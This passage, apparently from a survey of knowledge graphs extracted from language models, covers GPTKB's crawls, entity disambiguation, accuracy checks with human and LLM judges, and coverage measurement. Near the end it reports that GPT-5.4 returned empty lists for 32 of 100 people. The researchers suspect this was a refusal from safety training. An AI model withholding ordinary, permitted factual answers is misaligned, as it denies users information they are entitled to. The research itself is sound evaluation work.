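The group later repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The crawl again went to a depth of ten, and the run took 18 days and cost $14,136. Merging reduced the relations from 936,000 to 381,000, a larger proportional cut than in the earlier run, and the classes from 220,000 to 32,000, a smaller proportional cut than before.

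### Why names make poor identifiers

GPTKB and GPTKB v1.5 identify an entity by its name. In v1.5, the city of Munich has separate pages named *Munich*, *Munich, Germany*, *Munich, Bavaria*, *City of Munich* and *München, Germany*. The crawl queried GPT-4.1 about each as if it were a different place. The *Munich* page lists ten cities under "sisterCity" and five under "twinTown", while the *Munich, Germany* page lists five under "twinCity". A query for Munich's twin towns returns five or ten cities, depending on the relation name used.

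Matching entities by name can also merge things that should be separate. *Munich* is a 2005 film by Steven Spielberg as well as a city. If the model returns (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), a program that matches names will link the actor to the city. The film will then have no entry of its own, and the crawl will never query the model about it separately, even if the model could return many triples about it.

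Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that when they identified entities by name, the Eurozone had 365 members in the graph. In GPTKB 2.0, the version they released in August 2026, it has 30. They count 21 actual members, and attribute most of the remaining excess to the graph treating countries and their governments as separate entities.

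Duplicates also use up the crawl's entity limit. Hu and colleagues built two small graphs about ancient Babylon, one with name matching and one with the new method, and stopped both at 2,700 entities. In the second graph, 883 of the entities had 4,670 names between them. Only 447 of those 883 appeared in the first graph, which hit the limit before reaching the rest. The first graph also combined Paris, the French city, with Paris, the Trojan prince.

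### Deciding identity during the crawl

GPTKB 2.0 gives every entity a number, a name and a one-sentence description, and keeps a list of the entity's other names. It settles identity while the crawl is running, because a mistake at this stage affects what the program asks next. The work proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 receives an entity's name and description and returns triples about it.
2. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, decides whether each object is a named entity. It sees the whole triple, since "01099" is a postal code in a triple about a district of Dresden but a band in a triple about one of its members.
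3. An embedding model finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini sees their descriptions together with the new triple, and chooses one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it chooses an existing entity, the program adds the new name to that entity's list.
4. If GPT-5-mini answers "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity from its name and the triple.
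5. A second round of matching concentrates on entities with exactly the same name. GPT-5-mini compares descriptions this time, and if it again finds no match, the entity enters the graph as new.

Suppose the graph already contains Munich with the description "The capital of the German state of Bavaria", and GPT-5.1 returns the triple about Mathieu Amalric. A city cannot be an actor's notable work, so GPT-5-mini should reject the match. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of a 2005 historical thriller, and the second round compares that description with any other entities called Munich. The film gets its own number. When it reaches the front of the queue, GPT-5.1 receives the description and returns facts about the film.

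The second round handles very common names. The graph contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", so the five candidates in the first round may not include the right one. Hu and colleagues built a smaller graph without the second round and checked 100 mentions that the program had matched to existing entities. For 22 of them, the graph contained a duplicate of the entity. Of 100 mentions that should have become new entities, the program wrongly merged five into existing ones.

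Running many decisions at the same time can also create duplicate entities. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" come up together and neither is in the graph yet, both will look new. The program therefore groups similar names and handles only the earliest mention from each group, leaving the others until later. It relaxes this rule for a name once it has processed the name more than 50 times. These delays help explain why the run took 70 days.

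| | GPTKB | v1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

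The entity counts are not comparable, because those for the first two graphs are mostly counts of names. In GPTKB 2.0, the program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The sizes also don't show how much each model knows. GPT-5.1 answered about one million requests for facts, so more than half a million entities in GPTKB 2.0 appear only in triples about something else. The crawl stopped before reaching them, whereas the single-topic crawls in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) usually ran out of new entities.

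Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind of identity decision by hand. Merging a mention into an existing entity was correct in 98 cases when the names matched and in 91 when they differed. All 100 pairs of entities that shared a name but had separate entries were different entities. To look for missed duplicates, they compared each of 100 entities with the 20 most similarly named ones, and found no duplicate in 95 cases. This check can't find duplicates whose names have little in common. For relations, 89% of merges and 91% of separations were correct. For classes, 87% of merges and 94% of separations were correct.

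The mistakes are often subtle. One merge combined two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart. Another combined GSettings, a programming interface for storing preferences on Linux, with dconf, the storage system behind it.

### Which model the graph describes

Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 an "epistemic twin" of GPT-5.1, but its contents also depend on two other models. GPT-5-mini classified objects as entities or non-entities and matched names that referred to the same thing, choosing from candidates that an embedding model from a different developer had selected.

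GPTKB's *OpenAI* page shows the difference this can make. GPT-5.1 gave "OpenAI Nonprofit" as the company's parent organization and "OpenAI Global LLC" as a subsidiary, both reasonable answers. GPT-5-mini matched both names to OpenAI itself, so the finished graph lists OpenAI as its own parent and its own subsidiary. The page also links the name "ChatGPT" to OpenAI in one triple and to the subscription product ChatGPT Plus in two others. A reader who trusted the links might conclude that GPT-5.1 confuses a company with its products, although its own answers do not.

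Hu and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini after a test in which it and GPT-5.1 each got 99 of 100 identity decisions right, so using GPT-5.1 throughout would probably have changed few links. But the test compared the decisions with the real world, and a correct merge can still hide variation in the model's answers. In the first GPTKB, three of the five entries for the Elbe gave its length as 1,094 km and two gave 1,091 km. These duplicates are a defect in a clean database, but they show researchers studying GPT-4o-mini that its answer varies, perhaps with the name in the question. When GPTKB 2.0 correctly merges such names, it queries the model about the river only once, so the graph doesn't record this kind of disagreement.

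The descriptions also affect the content, because GPT-5.1 receives them as input before it generates facts. One GPTKB page describes the entity "KB" only as distinct from something called "Kt" and probably belonging to "the same domain". GPT-5.1 wrote this description from a triple that distinguishes Kt from KB. KB might be a kilobyte, a company or a chess piece, and the description would not help GPT-5.1 determine which when prompted for more facts.

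Readers can check these decisions on the project's website. GPTKB's *Triple T85917* page, for example, lists the five steps behind the statement that the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich is a notable university in Germany. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) shows how to trace why "The Big Apple" leads to New York City. GPT-5-mini matched the two using a triple that contrasts the Big Apple with the Emerald City. The website also keeps GPT-5.1's original wording, which is better evidence about GPT-5.1 than the merged entities and relations.

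### Facts that do not fit into a triple

The distance between Chemnitz and Dresden involves two cities and a number, but a triple has room for only two of these besides the relation. GPT-5.1 put one city into the name of the relation, producing (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). A person can read this easily, but a program treats "distanceToDresden" as a relation with no connection to the entity Dresden. A search for everything linked to Dresden will not find this triple, and a query for distances between cities will miss it unless the program also looks inside relation names. The OpenAI page has a similar relation, "roleOfSamAltman", whose object is "Chief Executive Officer".

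Elsewhere, GPT-5.1 returned (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), which names both places but omits the distance. A human checker marked the triple as implausible. The model may well have a figure for the distance, but the triple has no slot for it.

The graph has 208,000 relations, and Hu and colleagues identify ones like "distanceToDresden" as one reason for the high number. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many different relationships GPT-5.1 distinguishes.

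Merging relations can make the problem worse. In GPTKB 2.0, the relation *memberStatesAreMemberOf* absorbed eight others, including "hasMemberOfOPEC". The invented triple (Persian Gulf, hasMemberOfOPEC, Kuwait), for example, is clumsy but understandable. After the merge it would become (Persian Gulf, memberStatesAreMemberOf, Kuwait), which no longer mentions OPEC and seems to make Kuwait an organization that states can join.

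Dates cause similar trouble, because many facts are true only for a time. Munich's population in v1.5 is "about 1.5 million" on one page and "approximately 1.5 million (2023)" on another, which includes the year in the value. GPTKB's page for *Munich, German Empire* gives "~500,000 (1910)" and also includes the period in the city's name. Wikidata avoids this by letting editors attach a date to a statement as a separate field. Without such a field, a program that compares the 1910 and 2023 figures may treat them as a contradiction or as facts about two cities.

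The extra fields in GPTKB 2.0 record wording rather than dates or third entities. Each fact has six terms: the numbers identifying its subject, relation and object, and the words GPT-5.1 used for each. The first downloadable version reduces these to plain triples. According to the dataset page for GPTKB, five differently worded facts about Vannevar Bush become identical in that file, and database software keeps only one of them. Loading the whole file removes about 570,000 lines this way. The loaded graph therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 produced a fact once or five times. The repeated lines in the file still show how many times, but not which wording belonged to which fact.

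## Checking whether the triples are true

To estimate a graph's accuracy, researchers draw a random sample of its triples, have people or a language model label each one, and report the share labelled true. For the three GPTKB graphs, this share ranges from 31% to 94.5%. The later graphs come from better models, but Hu and colleagues also changed how they checked the triples, which greatly affected the results.

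### Three votes per triple

Hao and colleagues paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge each BertNet triple as true, false or unjudgeable. Two matching votes decided the outcome. A triple with one vote of each kind lowers the accuracy as much as a false one does.

Under the instructions, a general statement only had to make sense to count as true. (Phone, at location, bag) counts as true, while (phone, at location, fridge) counts as false because people don't usually keep phones there. (Bob, good at, football) is unjudgeable because nobody knows which Bob it refers to. Workers were supposed to mark strange statements as false and to search Google when a triple concerned a particular person or place. The recommended time was about 20 seconds per triple.

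The workers often disagreed. Hao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. So three other workers might well have reached a different verdict on many triples. Random disagreements partly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of triples, so the estimated accuracy of a whole graph is more reliable than the verdict on any one triple. But averaging would not correct for a shared tendency to accept anything that sounds sensible.

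### Accuracy depends on the cut-off

BertNet ranks entity pairs by score, so users can enlarge a graph by accepting lower scores. Hao and colleagues searched RoBERTa for up to 50,000 pairs per relation, then cut each ranking at three different points to produce graphs they call RobertaNet. The strict cut-off keeps every pair that scores at least a tenth as high as the tenth-ranked pair. The middle cut-off uses the hundredth-ranked pair in the same way, and the loose one keeps the higher-scoring half of all the pairs found. The first two rules make sense only for probabilities, so they presumably converted the log-probabilities back.

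| Relations | Cut-off | Triples | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from ConceptNet | strict | 6,700 | 88.0% |
| 20 from ConceptNet | middle | 24,300 | 81.6% |
| 20 from ConceptNet | loose | 230,000 | 55.0% |
| 12 written by the researchers | strict | 2,200 | 81.8% |
| 12 written by the researchers | middle | 7,300 | 68.6% |
| 12 written by the researchers | loose | 23,600 | 58.6% |
| 487 derived automatically | strict | 122,000 | 65.3% |

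These averages understate how often the lower-ranked triples are false, because each larger graph probably includes the true triples from the smaller one. The middle ConceptNet graph has about 19,800 true triples (81.6% of 24,300), and the largest has about 126,500 (55.0% of 230,000). If the middle graph is nested in the largest, about 106,700 of the 205,700 added triples are true, or 52%. The same calculation gives 79% for the triples added between the strict and middle cut-offs. The three graphs should be nested because they come from the same rankings, except perhaps for relations where the scores fall so slowly that the middle cut-off keeps more than half of the pairs.

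An accuracy figure for RobertaNet therefore means little without the cut-off. Someone who plans to check every triple before using it might prefer the largest graph despite its 55% accuracy, because it has more than six times as many true triples as the middle one.

Accuracy also depends on the relations. With the strict cut-off, it is 88.0% on ConceptNet's relations but 65.3% on the 487 automatic ones, which Hao and colleagues derived from a test of analogies. Each automatic relation had only two example pairs, and some are as obscure as "Proof of A requires B".

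Crawls don't produce a ranked list that can be cut short to raise accuracy, but a model can still score well by returning few facts. When Hu and colleagues were choosing a model for GPTKB 2.0, they checked 200 triples per model by hand. The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, had the highest share of true triples at 86.5%, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5-nano typically returned eight triples per entity and GPT-5.1 returned 47, so GPT-5.1 gave more than five times as many true facts per entity.

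### Checking triples against search results

Hu and colleagues automated the checking for the first GPTKB. A program searched the web for each triple's subject and object and collected five snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with its results. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then had to decide whether the snippets supported the triple, without relying on what it had learned in training.

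The judge gave each triple one of four labels: "true" if the snippets directly support it, "plausible" if they are consistent with it but do not confirm it, "implausible" if they do not fit it, and "false" if they contradict it. Of 1,000 sampled triples, the judge labeled 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the entities exist, again using five search results each. They verified 74%, judged another 9% plausible, and found no adequate support for the other 17%. The verifiable share fell with distance from the seed, to about 70% at the tenth step. GPT-4o-mini seems to have invented some of the entities by continuing a numbered series, as with the fictional characters "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

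To compare models, Hu and colleagues applied the checks to crawls of about 20,000 entities each. The judge confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the models differ, because the crawls were about the same size and were checked in about the same way. Llama 3.1 70B may have had an advantage because it judged its own triples, but GPT-4o still scored higher. The GPT-4o-mini sample came from the first five layers of the existing graph, which may be why it scored 38% here and 31% for the whole graph.

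### What "plausible" hides

The 61% of triples labelled plausible could range from well-known facts to inventions. For example, GPT-4o-mini made up a name for the spouse of the cartoonist Jorge Cham. A search for the two names would probably return pages about Cham's comics, and if none of them discussed his family, the judge would have no reason to reject the triple. A correct but minor detail about him could get the same label. The snippets therefore confirm 31% of the triples but don't show whether the true share is closer to 31% or to 92%.

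For GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of search, but the judge had only three labels: true, plausible and false. The results were 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so a higher true share was to be expected. But the false share also nearly tripled, from 7% to 19.5%, which suggests that the judge labelled many triples true or false that it would previously have labelled plausible. Hu and colleagues also checked 100 triples by hand and found 75% true and 14% incorrect. They could not decide on the rest, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

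Ghosh and colleagues broke down the v1.5 results by subject. The share of true triples ranges from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations. Politics has the highest share of false triples, at 27.3%, and no plausible ones. They attribute this to GPT-4.1 mirroring the polarized way people discuss politics. A simpler explanation is that the sample was tiny, since eight true and three false triples would give exactly the reported 72.7% true and 27.3% false.

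Researchers also differ on whether to count undecided cases when they calculate accuracy. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles and checked a random sample. GPT-4.1-nano extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, if there was one. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision from the same verdicts but omit the undecided claims, which gives 97.1%.

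### Facts that are not on the web

Obscure facts are the hardest to check. In LLMpedia, Wikipedia supported 94.0% of claims in articles one step from the seed but only 56.0% in those six steps away. The share of claims left undecided rose from 4% to 43%, while the share contradicted never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not produce more falsehoods farther from the seed, and that the evaluation lacks the evidence to check many of its claims there.

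The low contradicted share is weak evidence for this. Wikipedia can contradict an invented birthplace only if it gives the real one, and its articles on obscure people often leave such details out. The less Wikipedia covers, the more claims end up undecided, whether true or invented. Searching beyond Wikipedia helps only partly. Of 433 sampled subjects with no Wikipedia article, Saeed and Razniewski found usable pages for 311 on a list of vetted websites, and these pages supported 57.6% of the claims.

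Ghosh and colleagues found no such decline in GPTKB v1.5. The share of true triples was about the same at every depth, even though fewer of the deeper entities appear in Wikidata. Their judge searched the whole web, so part of the decline in LLMpedia is probably due to gaps in Wikipedia.

Triples about entities that don't exist are even harder to check, because few web pages would mention that the entities don't exist. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) made up 100 such entities, including the "Valdora Strait" and the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", and used GPTKB's prompt to request facts about each. The right answer is an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned 213 triples about 22 of the entities, Llama 4 Scout returned 617 about 91, and DeepSeek V3.2 returned 1,944 about 43. A triple that places the Valdora Strait in a particular sea contradicts nothing on the web, so a lenient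 judge might well call it plausible.

### From 31% to 92.8%

For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues let the LLM judge write its own search queries. They also gave it the one-sentence description of the subject that GPT-5.1 had written during the crawl. In a second paper on the same graph, they report results from judging without that description. The table shows the results for all three graphs.

| Graph and check | Triples checked | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
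|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, LLM judge | 1,000 | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| v1.5, LLM judge | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
| 2.0, LLM judge with description | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.0, LLM judge without description | 1,000 | 80.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 2.0, human judge with description | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The first and third rows differ in the model, the search method and the information given to the judge, so they don't show that GPT-5.1 is three times as accurate as GPT-4o-mini. The description alone accounts for almost 13 percentage points.

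The description helps partly by identifying whom or what the triple is about. GPTKB 2.0 has an entry for a John Martin who represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress. A judge who sees only the name may find pages about another John Martin and reject a correct triple. The description could also mislead the judge, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. If GPT-5.1 has invented an entity, the description presents it as real, and other invented triples about it may then look consistent with the description. Either effect could explain the gap between 80.0% and 92.8%. The test in which people judged 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true also left out the descriptions, so human checks show a similar gap. This makes it more likely that the gap comes from identifying the right entity, although a description can mislead people too.

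The results also depend on the judge. Hu and colleagues compared three LLM judges on triples without descriptions. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, labelled 79.9% true and 19.9% false. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 76.2% true and 1.7% false, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.9% true and 1.4% false. Both wrote their own queries and called most of the remaining triples plausible, a label that Llama 4 Scout never used. The judges roughly agree on how much of the graph is true, but Llama 4 Scout may overstate how much is false. The 19.5% false share for v1.5 may be too high as well, because it also came from a Llama model with fixed queries.

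Comparing models fairly requires using the same prompt and judge for each. Giordano and Razniewski did this for 20 models in September and October 2026, using GPTKB's prompt and Gemma 4 26B as the judge. For each entity, they collected a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and they counted a triple as correct only if the ten most relevant passages supported it. The supported share was 67.1% for GPT-5.4, 70.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Nano had the highest share, 82.7%, but again produced few triples.

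GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.1, yet its 67.1% is far below the 92.8% for GPTKB 2.0. The stricter check is a likely reason. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 documents contain only 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. The collection must therefore have lacked support for many true triples. This makes Giordano and Razniewski's figures better for ranking models than for estimating how often a given model is right.

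### How certain the 94.5% is

In the human check of GPTKB 2.0, 189 of 200 triples (94.5%) were labeled true. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n triples is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.016 here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 91.3% to 97.7%. This formula is slightly inaccurate for shares near 100%. Wilson's method corrects for that and gives 90.4% to 96.9%. By that estimate, between 1.2 and 3.7 million of the graph's 38.4 million triples would not be labeled true.

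The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling the triples, but not from the judgement of the person who labelled them, who was one of the paper's authors. A second author labelled 100 of the same triples and marked 90% true. The two agreed on 90 of the 100, only about five more than if they had assigned "true" at random 94.5% and 90% of the time. Some labels are debatable. For example, one triple labelled false gives unemployment as the main subject of *The Theory of Wages*, a book by the economist John Hicks, and another reader might have chosen "implausible".

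An LLM judge's errors can shift the result in either direction. Suppose the judge labels a share s of the true triples as true, and also a share f of the others. If it labels a share q of the whole sample as true, the real share is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For GPTKB 2.0, q is 0.928. If s is 0.97 and f is 0.1, the real share is about 95%. If f is instead 0.6, because the judge accepts most of the bad triples, the real share is about 89%. Giordano and Razniewski's judge matched human labels in 83% of cases, but many combinations of s and f could produce that rate of agreement. Estimating f also requires a good number of bad triples, and only 11 of the 200 triples in the human sample were not labelled true.

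Saeed and Razniewski handled this better by having a person review 33 of each kind of verdict their judge gave on Wikipedia evidence. The person considered only 24 of the 99 claims contradicted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong in that person's view. Errors at this rate barely affect the 68.4% of claims judged supported, but they make the 1.2% judged contradicted much less certain.

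### Filtering for truth

Deleting every triple that fails the check makes sense when building a reliable database, but it can make the graph a worse record of the model. A false triple, like the one about baking cakes at 450°F, can still be faithful to the model.

Keeping only the confirmed triples in GPTKB v1.5 would remove about a quarter of the graph. The triple about William McKinley should be among those removed, and if GPT-4.1 does give that answer when asked, the filtered graph would omit something real about the model. The filtered graph would also contain hardly any errors, although the model makes many. Since models' consistent mistakes tend to differ, filtering would make the graphs of two models look more alike than the models are.

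*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* distinguishes between beliefs that a model takes directly from its training text and beliefs it forms by combining pieces of information. Web checks probably confirm the first kind more often, because the training text is often still online. A conclusion that the model inferred may have no matching page even when it is correct, so removing every triple without a matching page could discard some of those that reveal most about how the model generalizes.

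However, some false triples do not reflect the model's own output. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from v1.5 that they could not verify as correct. In 32, the object was wrong, often because it belonged to a related entity. McKinley, for instance, had represented a different Ohio district. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the program had merged distinct relations. One of these gives the television series *Connections* the "method" tt0078588, its identifier in the film database IMDb. GPT-4.1 may well have returned the identifier under a sensible relation name, in which case deleting the triple would make the graph more faithful to the model. A check against the web cannot distinguish errors introduced by the program from the model's own mistakes.

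Researchers can avoid some of this loss by storing the verdict with each triple instead of deleting the triples that fail. The GPTKB v1.5 website does this on a page that compares five models on 100 entities and marks whether the web check confirmed each triple. Hu and colleagues used the page to find that a GPT model and a Llama model both give a wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A truth filter would have removed both dates and the evidence that the two models share this weakness.

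## Measuring how much of the model's knowledge is missing

Researchers can estimate a graph's accuracy by checking a random sample of its triples, but they can't estimate its coverage this way because the sample contains none of the missing facts. To measure coverage, they need a separate list of facts to compare with the graph, and the result depends heavily on which list they use. A list taken from a database or documents shows which recorded facts the graph lacks, but not whether the model knows them. To measure how much of the model's own knowledge is missing, researchers have to examine the model itself, by questioning it directly or, if they have its weights, by looking for facts that its internal activity reflects but its answers don't.

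### Ranking known facts

Hao and colleagues tested BertNet's scoring function on facts from ConceptNet and LAMA. For each true triple they made a false one by randomly replacing an entity or the relation, then ranked all the triples by score. At each cut-off they calculated precision, the share of triples above the cut-off that are true, and recall, the share of all true triples that are above it. If a test has 100 true and 100 false triples, and 72 of the top 80 are true, precision is 90% and recall is 72%.

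Scoring with many prompts worked best on both sets of facts, followed by the best single automatic prompt and then the human-written prompt. Using many prompts also outperformed COMET, a model trained on ConceptNet to predict a triple's tail, and LPAQA on LAMA's facts. These results support combining prompts more clearly than the human ratings do, since in those ratings many prompts did worse than a single prompt on five of the 14 relations.

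However, random replacement probably makes the false triples easy to spot. Replacing "soup" in (rice, ingredient for, soup) might produce (rice, ingredient for, conviction), which a model can reject without knowing anything about cooking. Replacing "soup" with a dish that contains no rice would be a harder test.

The test is also a poor measure of coverage, because Hao and colleagues supplied both entities of every triple. In a real extraction, BertNet has to find the pair among billions of possible pairs. A true triple could rank near the top in the test and still be missing from the graph because one of its entities has three tokens, or because other pairs filled the candidate list. To measure coverage, one would run the search and count how many of ConceptNet's triples it returned.

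### Why novelty is not coverage

Hao and colleagues report the novelty of the graphs they extracted with ConceptNet's relations. Novelty is the share of entities that do not appear in ConceptNet. It rose from 64.4% with the strict cut-off to 68.8% with the middle one and 87.0% with the loose one, while accuracy fell.

Hu and colleagues searched Wikidata for 2,000 subjects from the first GPTKB. They found the exact name for 24% and a similar one for another 6.5%, which left 69.5% apparently new. A separate estimate that averaged over the layers of the crawl gave 63%. For GPTKB 2.0, they checked 1,000 entities and found that 36.8% were not in Wikidata. Part of the drop may come from better handling of names, since when a graph lists the Elbe five times, some of the variants can look like new entities.

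Most of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 that are missing from Wikidata seem to be real. Human checkers verified 90.5% of them, compared with 96.0% of the graph's entities overall. The new entities are mostly obscure, and 62.5% occur only once in the graph.

Novelty is the share of extracted entities that are missing from the reference, so it doesn't measure coverage, which is the share of the reference's entities that were extracted. If 63.2% of the 1.6 million entities in GPTKB 2.0 are in Wikidata, the two have about a million entities in common, less than 1% of Wikidata's 113 million. Neither percentage measures how much GPT-5.1 knows, because many of Wikidata's entries are formulaic records, a large share of them bibliographic, and the crawl stopped with entities still left to query.

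Errors can increase novelty too. Of the 41 triples about Vannevar Bush in the first GPTKB, more than ten were not in Wikidata. One of these gives a number of children for Bush that is off by one.

### What open-ended requests leave out

Giordano and Razniewski also measured coverage for their 20 models, using the Wikipedia articles and web results they had collected to check accuracy. They used Llama 4 Scout to extract reference triples from these texts. The judge then saw everything the tested model returned about the entity and decided whether each reference triple followed from it. They used 500 entities and sampled 1,000 reference triples per model.

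Gemini 3 Flash covered 34.9% of the reference triples, the most of any model. GPT-5.4 covered 26.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0% and GPT-5 Nano 8.9%. In a preliminary run, Claude Opus 4.6 returned only five triples about a building called the Donald L. Conner House and left out its architect, address and construction date, all of which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave.

The judge was sometimes too literal. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not accept that it was a "branch line". In about 7% of the undecided verdicts, the judge noted that a fact was not stated explicitly. Counting all of those as covered would raise average coverage by only about five percentage points. A larger reference would probably lower coverage, because additional documents tend to add more obscure facts.

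Low coverage could simply mean that the models lack the facts. But when Giordano and Razniewski changed the request, the same models stated many more of them:

| Model | Change | Coverage | Share of triples supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | low to high reasoning effort | 17.2% → 30.6% | 70.8% → 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | smallest to largest suggested number of triples | 20.7% → 27.4% | 65.9% → 55.1% |
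| DeepSeek V3.2 | smallest to largest suggested number of triples | 19.6% → 27.2% | 55.6% → 32.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | GPTKB's prompt to LMCRAWL's | 6.4% → 12.8% | 43.1% → 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | free choice of relations to a fixed list | 24.6% → 11.7% | 54.9% → 77.3% |

At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned no triples for 90 of the 500 entities and averaged 11 per entity. At high effort, it returned none for 15 entities and averaged 23. Its weights were the same both times, so a graph built at low effort would have missed many facts that the model could state. Some of the extra coverage may come from lucky guesses, since the share of triples that were supported fell. Effort mattered much less for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose coverage changed by less than three percentage points.

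No single prompt was best for every model. LMCRAWL's prompt doubled Llama 4 Scout's coverage but reduced GPT-5.4's from 24.6% to 20.7%.

Models may also withhold information on certain subjects. In a separate test with 100 entities from each of ten domains, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, but for no more than 16 entities in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was refusing to discuss people, perhaps because of its safety training. They didn't check this by asking it direct questions about those 32 people.

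Successive models show a similar pattern. In an earlier test on 200 entities, GPT-5.2 covered only 17% of the reference triples, less than GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4. Yet 86% of its triples were supported, the highest share in the series. A more cautious style of answering explains this more simply than a loss of knowledge, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have lost a large body of facts in one version and regained it two versions later.

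LLMpedia has a model write whole articles, which gives it room to state more facts, but the project's checks cannot measure coverage. Saeed and Razniewski look for evidence only on the claims an article makes, so they never check the facts it omits. In a later paper on the project's website, they call the model's main failure "silence, not error", because far more claims were unverifiable than contradicted. But the model did make those claims, and they were unverifiable because Wikipedia doesn't address them.

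They also warn that an omitted fact is not evidence that the model lacks it. Similarly, a missing entity is not evidence that the model doesn't know it. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's article on the Association for Computational Linguistics leads to no further articles because the run ended before the program processed its links. When Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of three models, only 7.3% appeared in all three sets. They attribute this to differences in what the models know. But models that know the same things could also produce a low overlap if they mention them in a different order and the crawls stop early.

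### Counting triples

The number of triples depends partly on the prompt, as the many GPTKB entities with exactly 10 or 50 triples suggest, so it cannot replace a measurement of coverage. Giordano and Razniewski tested this by changing the number of triples suggested in GPTKB's prompt. When the prompt suggested 5 to 10 triples for popular subjects and one for others, GPT-5.4 covered 20.7% of the reference. Coverage rose to 27.9% with 33 to 66 triples for popular subjects and 3 to 7 for others, but tripling those numbers did not raise it further. A low suggestion therefore leaves out facts that GPT-5.4 would otherwise output, but a high one does not extract all of its knowledge.

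Across models, the number of triples per entity had almost no correlation with a score combining coverage and supported share (r = 0.06). Qwen 3.5 27B returned 60 triples per entity and covered 16.6% of the reference, while GPT-5.4 returned 20 and covered 26.4%. A longer list may contain more errors, or more correct facts that are missing from the reference.

Hu and colleagues treat GPTKB as a lower bound on the knowledge of GPT-4o-mini, because a better prompt might have drawn out more. They use it to estimate how densely the model stores facts. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but outsiders estimate it at around 8 billion weights. Dividing that by GPTKB's 101 million triples gives about 79 weights per triple.

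The lower-bound argument works only for triples that reflect stored facts, but the 101 million also include duplicates, lucky guesses and inventions. If we count only the 31% of triples that the web check confirmed, the model has about 255 weights per triple, and some of those triples could still be guesses.

The graph also doesn't show how far the model's actual knowledge exceeds the lower bound. Hu and colleagues mention a theoretical limit of about four weights per triple, derived from work on synthetic data, though they doubt it applies to real text. If it did, a model of this size could hold 2 billion triples, and GPTKB would contain about 5% of that number.

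### Encoded but not recalled

Direct questions remove one obstacle, because each question specifies which fact the model should give. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it encodes but fails to recall.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model encodes a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the second entity appears, typically about 100 words. The model then either continued the text or answered a question about the missing entity. To test whether the model knows the fact, they removed the text and asked four questions, two differently worded ones for each entity.

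The model answered each question eight times, and its grade was:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

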